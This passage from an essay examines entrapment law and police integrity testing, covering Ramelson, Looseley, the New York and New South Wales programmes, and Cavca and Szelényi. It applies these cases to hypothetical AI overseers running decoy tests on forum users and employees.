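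In an earlier case about an online chat room, *Factum of the Intervener, British Columbia Civil Liberties Association* (2021) argued that police should produce strong evidence of crime in the targeted space, such as recent statistics. It also argued that an officer who enters a forum with an obviously illicit persona has already made an offer. In Ramelson, the Court accepted an experienced inspector's testimony without detailed statistics, and held that the offer came only when the officer mentioned the age. In Ahmad's companion appeal, the Independent Criminal Defence Advocacy Society went further and argued that the exception for places was designed only for street crime committed in person.

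Other critics think the Canadian rule restricts the police too much. Justice Moldaver, writing for the four dissenters in Williams's case, wanted entrapment to cover only abusive police conduct that undermines society's sense of justice. In *Entrapment Minimalism*, Penney (2019) proposed dropping the test of reasonable suspicion or a bona fide inquiry. That would leave people unprotected against an AI overseer that politely offers everyone it can reach a chance to commit a crime.

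The Supreme Court of Canada applied its reasoning in *Ramelson* to three other Project Raphael defendants on the same day, and all three lost. One of them, Haniffa, argued that police who suspect only a place should be limited to offering the exact crime they suspect there. Justice Karakatsanis thought that requiring police to define the space precisely was enough protection. In another of these appeals, *R. v. Dare*, the Court relied on its reasons in *Ramelson*.

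The result could be different on a dating app. Earlier in 2022, the Ontario Court of Appeal left open whether police entrapped a man on Grindr, the app in the Michigan case of Aaron Nowicki. Grindr serves a sexual minority and most people use it for lawful reasons, so Canadian police would need to show that their target was more precise than the whole app.

### The English approach: an unexceptional opportunity

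English judges put more weight on how ordinary the offer was. In the House of Lords' *R v Looseley* (2001), Lord Nicholls wrote that the state must not lure people into crime and then prosecute them, but that police may sometimes take part in a crime. His examples were plain-clothes officers behaving like any other customer when they bought cans of lager from a shop not licensed to sell them singly, or hailed a taxi outside its licensed area. He thought it would plainly be objectionable to prosecute a vulnerable addict who supplied drugs only after an officer had badgered him with offers of ever larger sums.

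The case summary *Police Entrapment is no defence to Criminal Act* distinguishes inciting a crime that the person would not otherwise have committed from providing an "unexceptional opportunity" to commit one. In one of the two cases before the Lords, an undercover officer had contacted the defendant, agreed a price and bought heroin from him three times, according to the Law Gazette's *Entrapment by undercover police officers*. The defendant pleaded guilty after the trial judge refused to stay the case. English courts can stay a prosecution, as Canadian courts do, or exclude the evidence.

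A later terrorism case, the Court of Appeal's *Ali Syed, R. v* (2018), shows what judges look for when the contact is online. A Security Service officer had posed as "Abu Yusuf" on a messaging app for almost five months. Haroon Syed's lawyers said that others had groomed him and put him in touch with the officer. The judges went through the messages in order and noted that Syed had asked for "gear" in the first conversation, and that nothing suggested the officer had come up with the idea of an attack.

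Whether an offer is unexceptional depends on where someone makes it. Project Raphael's advertisements looked much like others in the same section of Backpage, and that similarity would help the police under the English approach. The same offer in a private message to a stranger would be much harder to call unexceptional.

Both countries developed these rules to control the state. 25 Bedford Row's *Private informant entrapment as a form of Abuse of Process* explains that English courts have historically treated entrapment by journalists and other private people differently. A forum owner who ran stings for their own purposes might therefore face fewer limits than the police.

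### Sending decoys to a whole forum or to one thread

Suppose that the police run an AI overseer on a forum for second-hand electronics with 50,000 members. Officers have traced 15 stolen phones to a single thread, where about 200 members buy and sell. The overseer could send every member a private message offering a stolen phone, or it could post the offer in that thread and wait for replies. A Canadian judge might apply the six factors as follows:

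| Factor | Private message to all members | Offer in one thread |
|---|---|---|
| Seriousness | Buying a stolen phone is much less serious than child luring, and hardly justifies testing 50,000 people | The crime is no more serious, but the test reaches far fewer people |
| Time, people and activities | The overseer reaches everyone at any hour, including people who came for repair advice | It mainly reaches people who are already trading phones |
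| Profiling or vulnerability | Choosing everyone avoids profiling, but this doesn't make the test any narrower | The traced phones are a fair reason to choose the thread, whereas its members' ethnicity would not be |
| Privacy | The overseer enters members' private inboxes | Anyone on the forum can read the thread, though later messages may be private |
| Free expression | Members may become wary of every stranger who writes to them | Any such effect is mostly limited to the thread |
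| Less intrusive methods | Officers could check the serial numbers of phones on sale | Officers could do the same here, and would have to explain why that is not enough |

The message to all members would almost certainly be entrapment, because the police have evidence about only one thread. If 2 percent of recipients accepted, the overseer would have 1,000 new suspects, most of whom had probably never opened the thread, compared with four if it had messaged only the thread's 200 users.

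The offer in the thread has a better chance but could still fail. The traced phones show that people sell stolen goods there, but the police would also need grounds to think that buyers know the phones are stolen. A thread in which sellers openly joke about where the phones came from would be better evidence of this than one in which they claim to have receipts. The police would also find it harder than in Project Raphael to argue that they had no alternative, since phones have serial numbers that can be traced.

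The overseer's post should also say that the phone is stolen, so that people who want a legal one can ignore it. The overseer could not use its suspicion about phones to justify offering something as different as stolen passports. If it wrote again to someone who had declined, or kept cutting the price until they agreed, the police might lose the case because the overseer had induced the crime, even though they had chosen the right thread.

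Unlike the officers in Project Raphael, the overseer could easily count how many people saw the offer, how many replied and how many declined. The police could give those totals to the court and delete the names of everyone who declined.

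## Police integrity tests in New York and New South Wales: what they found

York Regional Police did not count how many people they tested for each arrest. Police forces that run stings on their own officers have published some figures, which give a rough idea of how many people fail. In these stings, called integrity tests, undercover staff stage a routine police task in which an officer could steal, take a bribe or break a rule, and record what the officer does.

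### How testers set up a scene

The simplest test is to hand an officer a "lost" wallet full of cash and see whether the officer turns it in. Charles Campisi, then head of the Internal Affairs Bureau of the New York City Police Department (NYPD), thought this was too obvious, because most officers would suspect a test. Newham's *Preventing Police Corruption* summarises a 2003 briefing in which Campisi described more convincing scenes to South African officials:

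- Complaints suggested that officers were stealing property near a hospital. An undercover officer dressed as a nurse gave a passing policeman a bag that someone had supposedly left behind. It held a local newspaper, a half-read book, shopping coupons and some cash, so that it seemed to belong to an ordinary person.
- The bureau staged a car crash after which one driver apparently needed medical attention. A police officer had to list the contents of the car, which included money or drugs and a hidden camera.
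- To test particular suspects, the bureau rented a flat for several weeks. Two undercover officers posed as a married couple and staged arguments until the local police were used to being called there. On the last visit the "husband" had fled, and the "wife" found an excuse to leave the officer alone with cash and valuables.

The Parliament of Australia's *Integrity testing* mentions other methods used elsewhere: leaving valuable goods at a staged burglary, offering a bribe, and putting false information in a database to see whether a suspected officer leaks it.

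Planting cash can be just a virtue test, but offering a bribe that the officer accepts would usually count as entrapment under Hill and colleagues' definition. In the rented flat, the "wife" also leaves so that the officer will wrongly think nobody is watching. New York's testers told prosecutors about each test in advance and took their advice on entrapment law. As Campisi summed up the rule, police may provide an opportunity but may not entice or coerce anyone.

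### Where the practice came from

The NYPD began testing its officers in the 1970s. The Knapp Commission, which was investigating corruption in the force, had found that ordinary detective work achieved little and that undercover stings worked better. Campisi said this was mainly because police corruption usually involves two guilty parties, and neither wants to report the other. Theft from a crime scene often has no witnesses.

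About twenty years later another inquiry, the Mollen Commission, found even worse corruption, and the NYPD set up a new Internal Affairs Bureau in 1993. New South Wales copied much of the New York model after its own royal commission in the 1990s. London's Metropolitan Police and the Australian state of Victoria introduced tests in 1998.

An employer checking expense claims has less need for such methods because it can compare the claims with receipts, while a cash bribe may leave no record.

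### Random and targeted tests

A targeted test is meant to catch or clear a person or group already under suspicion, usually because of a complaint or a pattern of behaviour. A random test can be given to any officer, and is mainly meant to deter misconduct by making officers think that any encounter could be staged.

In practice, random and targeted tests overlap. Campisi classed the bag at the hospital as a random test because the bureau did not know which officer would walk past, but it had chosen the place because of complaints. A Canadian court might recognise this as suspicion of a place rather than a person. The Commission to Combat Police Corruption, which monitors the NYPD's anti-corruption work, notes in its *Fifth Annual Report of the Commission* (2001) that even random tests often took place where there was some general sign of risk.

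Australian forces have preferred targeted tests to random ones. *Police Integrity Testing in Australia* (Prenzler and Ronken, 2001) reports that, of the country's eight police agencies, three ran targeted tests. None ran random tests, except for drugs and alcohol, because of legal, ethical and practical concerns. *Senior police managers' views on integrity testing, and drug and alcohol testing* (Prenzler, 2006) surveyed 114 senior managers, most of them Australian, and found very high support for targeted tests in serious cases and moderate support for random ones. The managers disagreed about using either kind for lesser misconduct.

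### How many officers failed

The published results vary widely. DCAF's *Police Integrity Testing* (2020), a guide from a Geneva foundation that advises governments on police reform, gives the New York total for 2002. City Journal, the magazine of a free-market think tank, reported on a separate New York programme that tested officers' tempers. Undercover officers played suspects, in a drug deal for example, and tried to bait the responding patrol officers into violence by insulting them.

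| Programme | Kind of test | Number of tests | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| New South Wales, up to 1999 | Targeted | 90 | 37% failed, 27% passed, 12% led to further investigation, 24% were inconclusive or abandoned |
| New York, 2002 | Total does not separate random from targeted | 486 | 54 people failed |
| New York, as Campisi described it in 2003 | Random and targeted | About 1,000 a year | 12 to 13 criminal failures, 23 to 30 administrative, 6 to 7 supervisory |
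| New York, use of force, over 12 months | Mostly officers thought to have a short temper | About 90 | 4 officers failed |

Of the New South Wales tests with a clear result, about 33 ended in failure and 24 in a pass. The force was testing people it already suspected, so the failure rate is weak evidence about its other officers. The tests led to 51 criminal charges, 54 percent of them against police and the rest against civilian staff and members of the public. Three officers lost their jobs and ten resigned, according to DCAF.

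The New York figures are hard to reconcile. The 2002 total implies a failure rate of about 11 percent if each test had one subject, while Campisi's numbers imply 4 or 5 percent. The NYPD may have counted tests or failures differently on the two occasions. On Campisi's figures, slightly more than 1 percent of tests caught an officer committing a crime. Most of the other failures were breaches of regulations, and a few were failures by commanders to supervise properly. Reading the overall failure rate as a rate of corruption would therefore overstate corruption several times over.

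City Journal took the low failure rate in the force tests as good news, especially since most of the officers were thought to be short-tempered. That may be right, but the insults may also have been too mild, or the officers may have guessed they were being tested. A union lawyer objected to "cops baiting other cops", and insulting someone until he hits you does come closer to inducement than leaving cash in a car. But police officers face insults regularly, so the scene was a fair sample of their work.

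### What the 1996 review found

A failure rate depends on the test as well as on the people who take it. The clearest evidence comes from a review of New York's random tests that the accounting firm KPMG carried out for the monitoring commission in 1996. DCAF reports three of its findings:

- In 15 of the 40 random tests reviewed, officers did not seem to notice the bait. Some never left the patrol car, or left the scene without asking standard questions.
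- In the first half of 1996, officers were alone in 18 percent of random tests, compared with 67 percent of targeted ones.
- Only 3 percent of random tests were of the most complex type, compared with 36 percent of targeted tests.

A test doesn't show whether an officer would have taken the money if he never saw it. If the NYPD recorded such cases as passes, its figures overstated the honesty that the tests had shown. An officer may also leave the money alone because a colleague is there to see him take it. This fits the dice experiments described earlier, in which people's honesty depended partly on how they would look to others.

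Targeted tests therefore differed from random ones in at least two ways. The officers tested were more likely to be corrupt, and they had a better opportunity to act corruptly. If targeted tests produce more failures, the better opportunity may explain some of the difference. To separate the two effects, a force would have to give suspected and unsuspected officers the same test under the same conditions.

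According to the Australian parliamentary report, the review concluded that the results of random testing did not justify its cost. The NYPD moved towards targeted tests but kept some random ones. The commission looked again at tests from 1998 and 1999 and found that the random scenes had become so routine that officers might recognise them. Some targeted tests did not match the allegation, and testers sometimes failed to record what happened.

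An AI overseer could easily fix several of these faults by sending the duplicate refund to each employee privately, varying the amount and date, and logging whether the employee opened the notification. But an employee who overlooks the refund appears to have kept it, unlike in the police tests, where an officer who overlooks a bag of cash appears to pass.

### How many of those who fail were already corrupt

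Even a test that works well can mostly catch people who were not corrupt beforehand. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company sends the duplicate refund to 10,000 employees. Among those who already cheat on their expenses, 90 percent keep the money. Among everyone else, the refund tempts 5 percent into keeping it. The meaning of a failure then depends on how common cheating was to begin with:

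| | 2% already cheat | 30% already cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Existing cheats who fail | 180 of 200 | 2,700 of 3,000 |
| Other employees who fail | 490 of 9,800 | 350 of 7,000 |
| Total failures | 670 | 3,050 |
| Share of failures who were already cheating | 27% | 89% |

Suppose a share *p* of staff already cheat, and an integrity test fails a share *s* of them and a share *t* of the others. The share of failures who were already cheating is then *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*t*). When *p* is small, even a low *t* produces many failures among staff who weren't cheating, because they are nearly everyone tested.

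Campisi believed that only a small percentage of officers were "bad apples", and used 1 percent as an illustration. At that rate, with the same hypothetical test, only 15 percent of those who failed would have been corrupt already. This is a strong argument for targeted testing, because good grounds for suspicion raise *p* before the test begins and so make a failure better evidence that the officer was already corrupt.

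Making the test less tempting can also help. If 2 percent of people already cheat, a smaller refund that tempted only 0.5 percent of the others, instead of 5 percent, would cut the number of others who fail from 490 to 49. If the test still caught 90 percent of the existing cheats, they would make up 79 percent of those who failed, up from 27 percent. Catching every existing cheat while still tempting 5 percent of the others would raise that share only to 29 percent.

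The company cannot calculate the number of cheats from the number of failures unless it knows what share of cheats its test catches and what share of other employees it tempts. In the first example, 200 of the 10,000 employees had been cheating and 670 failed the test. If 3,350 had been cheating, a test that caught only 20 percent of them and tempted nobody else would also produce 670 failures.

New York's random tests needed actors, props and hidden cameras, so their cost limited how many people the NYPD could test. Software removes much of that limit, as it has for employers who send fake phishing emails to their staff. If an AI overseer tested employees every month, and those who had not been cheating had an independent 5 percent chance of failing each test, about 46 percent of them would fail at least once in a year. The real figure would probably be lower because the same people would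 tend to fail repeatedly, but the overseer could still report a large part of the workforce.

### Richard Arroyo and the $20 bill

The 490 employees in the example did keep money that was not theirs, unlike people who get a false positive on a medical test and have nothing wrong with them. A failed test shows that someone did wrong once, but it is weaker evidence that they had done it before or would do it without the tester's help.

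Judges in New York disagreed about how much weight to give a single incident in the case of police officer Richard Arroyo. An undercover colleague pretended to be drunk in a car parked illegally near a fire hydrant. The test targeted Arroyo's partner, but a video showed Arroyo taking $55 from the car, moving a $20 bill to his other hand, and counting out only $35 outside. He later told investigators that he had returned everything. He admitted the theft at his disciplinary trial. The police commissioner dismissed him, and he lost his pension as a result.

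In *Matter of Arroyo v O'Neill* (2019), three of the five judges of the Appellate Division, First Department, thought this penalty shockingly unfair. Arroyo had served for nearly twenty years with no formal disciplinary record and 38 medals, and they called the theft an "aberration". Justice Richter, dissenting in part, thought that stealing from an apparently drunk member of the public and then lying about it justified dismissal, however small the sum. She cited an earlier case in which an officer with 15 years' service lost his job for shoplifting goods worth $4.17.

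In *Matter of Arroyo v O'Neill* (2020), the New York Court of Appeals sided with the dissenters and restored Arroyo's dismissal. The judges decided only that the penalty did not shock one's sense of fairness, a test that leaves the commissioner wide discretion. They did not need to decide whether Arroyo had been corrupt before he met the undercover officer.

The bureau had chosen to test Arroyo's partner, so for Arroyo the test was in effect random. The bureau's reasons for suspecting his partner were not evidence that Arroyo stole habitually. His false statements are a separate matter, because he made them after the test and nobody had invited him to lie. An employer could dismiss someone for a single theft without claiming to have exposed a habit, but it would be punishing an act that might never have happened without its bait.

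### Whether testing deters misconduct

The best defence of random testing is that it prevents wrongdoing by people who never fail a test. DCAF argues that corrupt officers often think they are too clever to attract suspicion, but that cleverness cannot keep anyone out of a random draw. It says that tests "have been proven to deter future violations", but cites no study that compares misconduct in similar units with and without testing.

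Campisi told the South African officials that complaints of serious misconduct and corruption had fallen by 50 percent in ten years, although the force had grown by 42 percent through mergers. But over that period the NYPD had also rebuilt its Internal Affairs Bureau and introduced drug tests for recruits and random ones for serving officers. Without a comparison group, nobody can tell how much of the fall came from integrity tests. The number of complaints also depends on whether the public thinks complaining is worthwhile.

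There is better evidence that testing affects what officers expect. In a Columbia University survey, officers guessed that the bureau ran about 6,000 tests a year, six times the real number. DCAF also says that New York officers reported many more attempted bribes after testing began, and that internal reports of corruption rose by 58 percent in Moldova. An officer who reports a bribe because he fears it is staged is still doing what the force wants. The reports do not show whether officers accepted fewer bribes when they were sure the offer was real.

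A union leader once asked Campisi's bureau to stop the tests. When it refused, he threatened to tell his members about them and advise them always to follow the regulations, which delighted the bureau. The NYPD similarly told the monitoring commission that even tests officers could easily recognise were a meaningful deterrent. The commission disagreed, and thought that recognisable tests lost some of their effect. Officers who can recognise a test may behave well only while they are being tested.

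A police force could measure deterrence by testing randomly chosen stations and comparing them with the rest on a separate measure, such as audits of seized property. An AI overseer could run such a trial fairly easily by sending decoy refunds to half of a company's offices and using ordinary audits to check claims in all of them. Staff would need to know which offices were subject to testing, since a programme can hardly deter people who have never heard of it.

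Secrecy also makes outside scrutiny harder. Campisi's bureau preferred not to reveal how many tests it ran, because rumours made officers overestimate their risk of being tested. The Commission to Combat Police Corruption's *Twenty-Second Annual Report of the Commission* (2025), which covers investigations from 2022 and 2023, has no separate section on integrity tests. Baltimore was more open about starting a programme in 2018. Police Magazine's *Baltimore Officers to Face Integrity Tests, New Commissioner Says* (2018) reports that commanders there might plant cash on a park bench, and that the commissioner said good officers had "nothing to worry about". An Australian publicity campaign had used a similar slogan. Such a slogan would be reassuring only if the test tempted almost nobody who was otherwise honest.

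### Morale and misuse

In 1993, the NYPD held 23 focus groups to ask more than 300 of its members about integrity tests. A lawyer later filed the report on these groups as evidence in *Schoolcraft v. The City Of New York et al* (2015). Every group accepted targeted tests of officers whom the department reasonably suspected. Most participants favoured random tests. Some thought the tests kept everyone "on their toes", while others found them insulting or said they made officers suspicious of one another. Participants doubted that random tests would deter the most corrupt officers.

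A few worried about being "in the wrong place" when a colleague was the target, as Arroyo later was. Others feared punishment for trivial breaches of procedure. The participants recommended that testers ignore such breaches, tell officers when they had passed, and record the pass in their files. Campisi's bureau preferred not to tell officers they had passed. This kept its methods secret, but it meant that honest officers were likely to hear of the programme only through rumour.

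Members of the Guardians Association, which represents Black officers, distrusted the tests most. Only two people in its focus group approved of random tests, and everyone in the group feared that the department could use either kind of test unfairly against minority officers. Some officers in other groups also suspected that supposedly random tests were aimed at particular people. DCAF warns that a police official could use tests to discredit a rival, and recommends special training for testers and an oversight committee to review their work.

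This kind of abuse could be easier with an AI overseer. A New York official who wanted to trap a rival might have needed undercover officers, a rented flat and a prosecutor's advice, and anyone involved could have objected. A manager with access to the expense monitor might only need to type a name. The company could guard against this by having someone outside the manager's department approve each targeted test. For random tests, it could record how the software drew the names, so that an employee who suspected a grudge could have an outsider check the draw.

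## Cavca v. Moldova: an inspector dismissed after an undercover bribe offer

Ivan Cavca, a Moldovan environmental inspector, lost his job over an integrity test that a judge had assessed in his absence. Richard Arroyo, by contrast, could answer the evidence against him at a disciplinary trial. In *Case of Cavca v. the Republic of Moldova* (2025), seven judges of the European Court of Human Rights unanimously found that Moldova had denied Cavca a fair hearing. They also held that a government may test officials it does not individually suspect.

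### The tree and the chainsaw

Cavca ran a local branch of Moldova's Environmental Protection Inspectorate and had a clean disciplinary record. In early 2019 the National Anticorruption Centre decided to test the inspectorate's staff at random. The Centre had statistics, reports by auditors and campaign groups, and confirmed cases of corruption among employees, but nothing that pointed to Cavca. A judge in Chișinău approved the plan that March.

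On 22 May someone rang Cavca's office to complain about illegal tree-felling. Cavca went to the spot and found that a man, whom the judgment calls S., had cut down a tree with a chainsaw. S. was an undercover tester. The encounter then went as follows:

1. S. suggested settling the matter without any paperwork and offered Cavca various items. Cavca later said that the offers included brandy, fish and money.
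2. Cavca refused, wrote up the offence and fined S.
3. S. came to the office with proof that he had paid. Cavca told him that he also had to confiscate the chainsaw, and S. replied that he had another one.
4. According to the government, Cavca gestured to S. to stop talking and they went outside. There he explained that he had had to write up the offence because someone had complained and a forester had been present. He promised to help in future if S. warned him ahead of time.
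5. S. asked whether Cavca needed the chainsaw. Cavca said yes and pointed out a car to put it in.

S. had a hidden recorder running throughout, but the two sides disagreed about what the recording proved. The Anticorruption Centre's representative said that Cavca had accepted before S. could finish the question. Cavca argued that S. had kept making offers until one succeeded.

The chainsaw was also an odd bribe. The state was about to confiscate it from S. anyway, so he lost nothing by giving it to Cavca, who later reimbursed the state for its value. Taking it looks at least as much like keeping confiscated property as like selling a favour, although the promise of future help brings it closer to a bribe.

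### What Law no. 325 allowed

Moldova tested Cavca under Law no. 325, which defines an integrity test as a simulated work situation in which a tester passively monitors and records an official's behaviour. The Anticorruption Centre had to identify a risk of corruption in a particular public body, then get a judge's permission to test that body's staff. Employers had to tell officials that tests could happen, and officials had to countersign the notice.

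An official who failed the test could face disciplinary action, including dismissal, but prosecutors could not use the evidence in a criminal trial. Other public employers could consult a record of the result for five years if the official had broken anti-corruption rules, or for one year if the official had only failed to report corruption.

In 2016, Moldova's Supreme Court reinstated an official whose employer had failed in its duty to tell him about the tests. Cavca cited that ruling and said that nobody had told him either, but the courts did not respond to the argument.

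The weakest part of the law was its procedure for deciding who had failed a test. The judge who had authorised the tests also assessed the results. In January 2020 he reviewed the recordings without summoning Cavca or the other officials, and concluded that they would have broken the rules even if the state had not been involved. He gave no reasons for this conclusion. The inspectorate could appeal against the decision, but Cavca could not.

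The inspectorate dismissed Cavca in May 2020, which kept him out of public service for five years. He challenged the dismissal at three levels of court and lost each time. None of the courts commented on his claim that S. had entrapped him.

### The European tests for incitement in criminal cases

Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights guarantees a fair hearing. Since *Teixeira de Castro v. Portugal* (1998), the European Court has treated a prosecution based on police incitement, its usual word for entrapment, as a possible breach of that right. It has developed a substantive test and a procedural test for such cases.

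Under the substantive test, judges decide whether incitement took place. In *Ramanauskas v. Lithuania* (2008), the European Court held that the authorities incite an offence when they go beyond an "essentially passive" investigation and influence someone so strongly that the person commits an offence they would not otherwise have committed. Under *Akbay and Others v. Germany* (2020), judges should examine whether the authorities had objective grounds to suspect that the person was involved in crime or predisposed to it, and whether the authorities pressured the person.

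In Michigan and Canada a defendant has to prove entrapment, but under *Bannikova v. Russia* (2010) the prosecution has to disprove incitement unless the defendant's claim is wholly improbable. A government that ran an undercover operation without formal authorisation and supervision may be unable to disprove it. The European Court considers supervision by a judge the most appropriate kind.

Under the procedural test, the European Court looks at how the national courts handled the claim of incitement. It applies this test when it finds incitement or when the evidence is too incomplete or contradictory to tell. The national courts must have made a proper effort to establish what happened. If there was incitement, they must exclude all the evidence it produced or do something with the same effect. The public interest in fighting crime does not excuse them from these duties.

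### How the European Court adapted the tests

Cavca's case was not criminal. Moldovan law classed his offence as disciplinary, the rules he broke applied only to public officials, and he risked dismissal but not prison or a large fine. States have more freedom in civil cases, which for this purpose include disputes over dismissal.

The European Court still drew on its criminal rulings. It reasoned that Cavca's behaviour could show an attitude unsuited to his job, but would be unreliable evidence of a disciplinary fault if S. had unduly induced it. The New York tests raise a similar problem, because a failure could reflect the test's design as much as the officer's character.

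The judges made three main adjustments:

- Creating an artificial situation to see whether an official follows the rules is not in itself entrapment. The authorities may test for corruption in this way because it is hard to detect otherwise.
- The authorities do not need to suspect the individual. When they test a group at random, they must instead clearly identify and prove a risk of corruption in that group.
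- Strong procedural guarantees must cover the planning, the execution and the evaluation of the test. The person tested must be able to challenge the result in court, and the court must deal properly with any claim of entrapment.

The judges wrote that integrity testing "cannot be considered incitement to commit an offence", partly because the official faces no criminal liability. That reason is weak, because whether S. pushed Cavca into taking the chainsaw does not depend on what the state did to Cavca afterwards. And if an integrity test could never be entrapment, there would be no reason to require courts to examine claims of entrapment. The judges' statement makes more sense as a claim about testing in general, which would still allow that a particular tester could go too far.

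### Why Moldova still lost

The European Court was satisfied with how Moldova had planned the tests. The Anticorruption Centre had shown a risk of corruption in the inspectorate, and a judge had reviewed whether the tests were needed and how testers would carry them out.

Cavca said that S. had renewed the offer after a refusal and even after paying the fine. The government replied that another person had been present the first time, so it was reasonable to try again. The European Court did not decide whether S. had behaved properly, but it found Cavca's claim arguable, which meant that Moldova's courts had to answer it.

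The only judge to address entrapment gave no reasons and had not heard from Cavca or the tester. The courts that did hear Cavca could not, by law, reopen the finding that he had failed the integrity test. Moldova's Constitutional Court had struck down this restriction in December 2021, but only for future cases and for the official who had brought the complaint. The courts refused Cavca's request to reopen his case.

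Cavca claimed €12,431 in lost salary. The European Court awarded him none of it, because it could not guess whether he would have kept his job after a fair hearing. It awarded him €1,375 for legal costs, and the judgment gave him a ground for reopening his case in Moldova.

S. probably entrapped Cavca under Hill and colleagues' definition, since S. solicited the wrongful act to expose whoever committed it. The European Court's definition is narrower because it excludes offences the person would have committed anyway.

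A company could easily repeat Moldova's mistake with the expense monitor. Suppose the monitor sends the duplicate refund, concludes from its own logs that an employee would have cheated anyway, and reports "failed" to a personnel department that has no power to question the result. The employee might get a long and polite hearing about the dismissal, but nobody at the hearing could examine what the monitor did.

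### The Venice Commission's objections and Hoppe's reply

The Venice Commission, a body of legal experts that advises European governments on constitutional questions, had criticised an earlier version of Law no. 325. In June 2014 four communist members of parliament challenged the law's application to judges, according to CRJM's *Newsletter no. 4* (2014), and Moldova's Constitutional Court asked the Commission for advice. The Commission welcomed efforts against corruption but made several objections that December:

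- The law did not require reasonable grounds for testing a particular person.
- The Anticorruption Centre drew up its own confidential testing plan, which the Commission doubted was adequate authorisation for undercover work.
- A tester who approaches a judge with a bribe commits a crime in fact, even if the law pretends otherwise and the tester does not mean the offer seriously. The Commission therefore regarded such a tester as an agent provocateur, someone who incites a crime in order to expose it.
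- Covert recording could intrude on judges' private lives, and such broad powers over judges could threaten their independence, as IPN's *Venice Commission offers opinion on integrity testing* also reports.

The Constitutional Court struck down parts of the law in 2015, and parliament amended it the following year, according to U4's *The efficacy of undercover integrity testing in preventing corruption*.

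Tilman Hoppe, a Berlin anti-corruption expert, argues in Verfassungsblog's *It's Not a Trap* (2025) that *Cavca* overruled the Commission. He says the Commission wrongly applied criminal standards to disciplinary cases and treated every test as an offer of a bribe. A tester might only apply for a passport and see whether the official asks for money, and calling that a provocation would be strange. Hoppe had helped with the scheme himself. His *Integrity Testing – Aspects of Implementation* (2014), written for the Council of Europe, answered the Anticorruption Centre's questions about applying the law.

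His passport example is a good answer to the claim that all integrity tests are entrapment. But "overruled" is too strong. The Commission had criticised a law that let the agency approve its own plans, while the European Court approved of an amended version that required a judge's permission. The two bodies do differ on individual suspicion, which the Commission wanted and the European Court did not require. In a 2015 opinion on a Ukrainian bill, the Commission warned only that integrity testing could amount to entrapment in certain circumstances, which is compatible with *Cavca*.

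The sources also disagree about whether the original law covered judges. Hoppe says that it excluded them and that the Constitutional Court misled the Commission. His 2014 paper also discusses the testing of judges as a future possibility. The Commission and the members of parliament who brought the challenge assumed that the law covered judges. If Hoppe is right, much of the Commission's concern about judicial independence did not apply to the original law.

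### Whether a tester may repeat the offer

The Commission thinks a tester who opens with a bribe has gone too far. Hoppe would let testers show from the start that they are willing to pay, for example by asking what they could do for the official to speed things up. He thinks officials must firmly rebuke an offer and report it, and that until they do, the tester may offer again, as S. did. Hoppe would forbid excessive bribes and emotional blackmail, and cites criminal cases in which agents offered about double the market price or made the target fear that someone would commit suicide.

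He also cites *Rotaru*, a criminal case in which the European Court accepted offers by undercover agents because the official had first shown that he was willing to ignore their offences. Cavca's case differs because he had written up the offence and imposed the fine before he showed any interest in a favour, so S. had no such sign at the time of the early offers.

The best argument for the second offer is that it tested whether Cavca would accept a bribe without the forester there. He may have refused at first because of the forester's presence, and by the government's account he said so himself. A refusal in front of a witness is weak evidence of what someone does alone, as the New York tests with a colleague present also suggest. This would justify repeating an offer once, in private, but not repeating it until the official refuses firmly enough.

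Hoppe's rule has another problem. Law no. 325 already required officials to report attempted bribery, and treated a failure to report as a lesser breach with a one-year record. If Cavca did not report the first offer, S. could have ended the test there with a valid result. By continuing, S. gave him the chance to commit the more serious breach, much as the Michigan police may have led Jayneel Jade from a lesser offence to a more serious one. An AI overseer could escalate more easily, because it could repeat an offer with almost no effort whenever an employee's refusal sounded hesitant.

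### A Hungarian ruling on random tests

Hoppe suggested that a single source of data might be enough to show a risk of corruption in a group, if a judge confirmed it. Eight months after his article, the European Court of Human Rights took a stricter view in *Case of Szelényi and Others v. Hungary* (2026). The applicants were a hospital doctor, an education expert, an adoption counsellor and a child-protection guardian. They objected that Hungarian law allowed the police to test them and secretly watch them during the tests.

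Hungary introduced integrity testing in 2011, mainly for law enforcement, and later extended it to most public healthcare workers and everyone employed under the interior minister. The police could test the same person three times a year, and each test could last 15 days and be extended once. They could secretly film workplaces and locate people's phones. Hungary's rules on using the results were the reverse of Moldova's. A failed test could not lead to disciplinary action, but the police had to pass on any evidence of a crime.

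The European Court found a breach of the right to private life. It held that the authorities cannot use integrity tests indiscriminately and must have intelligence suggesting that "the employee or employees in question may be corrupt". Hungarian law did not specify what grounds justified a test. A prosecutor had to approve each one, but the police did not have to supply supporting evidence. Those tested later learned that a test had taken place but not what the police had done, so they could hardly complain about it.

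The government argued that the applicants had accepted all this by signing their contracts or staying in their jobs. The judges were not persuaded, because this argument amounted to telling the applicants to change jobs. An employer who cites a staff handbook clause to justify covert tests would be making much the same argument.

The Hungarian ruling is hard to reconcile with *Cavca*, where the authorities had no intelligence about Cavca himself. The rulings are compatible if "employees" can mean a whole group in which the authorities have proved a risk, as they had at the inspectorate. The cases also concern different rights, since Cavca complained about his hearing and the Hungarians about surveillance.

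The United Nations' advice is also mixed. A 2004 handbook quoted in *Cavca* recommends including random tests, so that being tested does not imply an accusation. The 2009 guide the judges relied on in *Szelényi* says testers need some intelligence suggesting that the employee may be corrupt.

### Did testing make officials report more bribes?

Supporters of Moldova's tests point to a sudden rise in reports of bribe offers. According to U4, officials made 18 reports of bribe offers and other improper influence in the seven and a half months of 2014 before testing began, and 158 in the four and a half months afterwards. The monthly rate rose from about 2 to 35.

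DCAF's figure of a 58 percent increase is far smaller, and its origin is uncertain. DCAF cites a 2013 source for it. Parliament adopted Law no. 325 on 23 December 2013, which probably explains why some accounts date testing to that year. But Hoppe's 2014 paper shows that the law took effect for most officials only on 14 August 2014, after an earlier start for the Anticorruption Centre's own staff. A 2013 source could not have measured the effect of tests that had not started. The 58 percent may describe something else, or the citation may have the wrong date, so the 2014 counts are better evidence.

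The timing of the rise suggests that the new law had an effect, but testing was not the only change. In *Integrity testing: Too effective for corrupt countries?* (2015), Hoppe writes that the authorities warned all officials beforehand and held 472 training sessions on how to respond to bribe offers. Officials who had just learned that they had to report bribe offers, and how to do so, might have reported more of them even without the tests.

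Hoppe adds that officials reported offers because they suspected a test and wanted to prove their honesty. Some of the 158 reports may therefore concern bribes that testers had offered. According to a note by the Government of Moldova, one of the law's aims was to increase reporting, so the rise counts as a success on that measure. The rise is weaker evidence that corruption fell, since officials do not report the bribes they accept.

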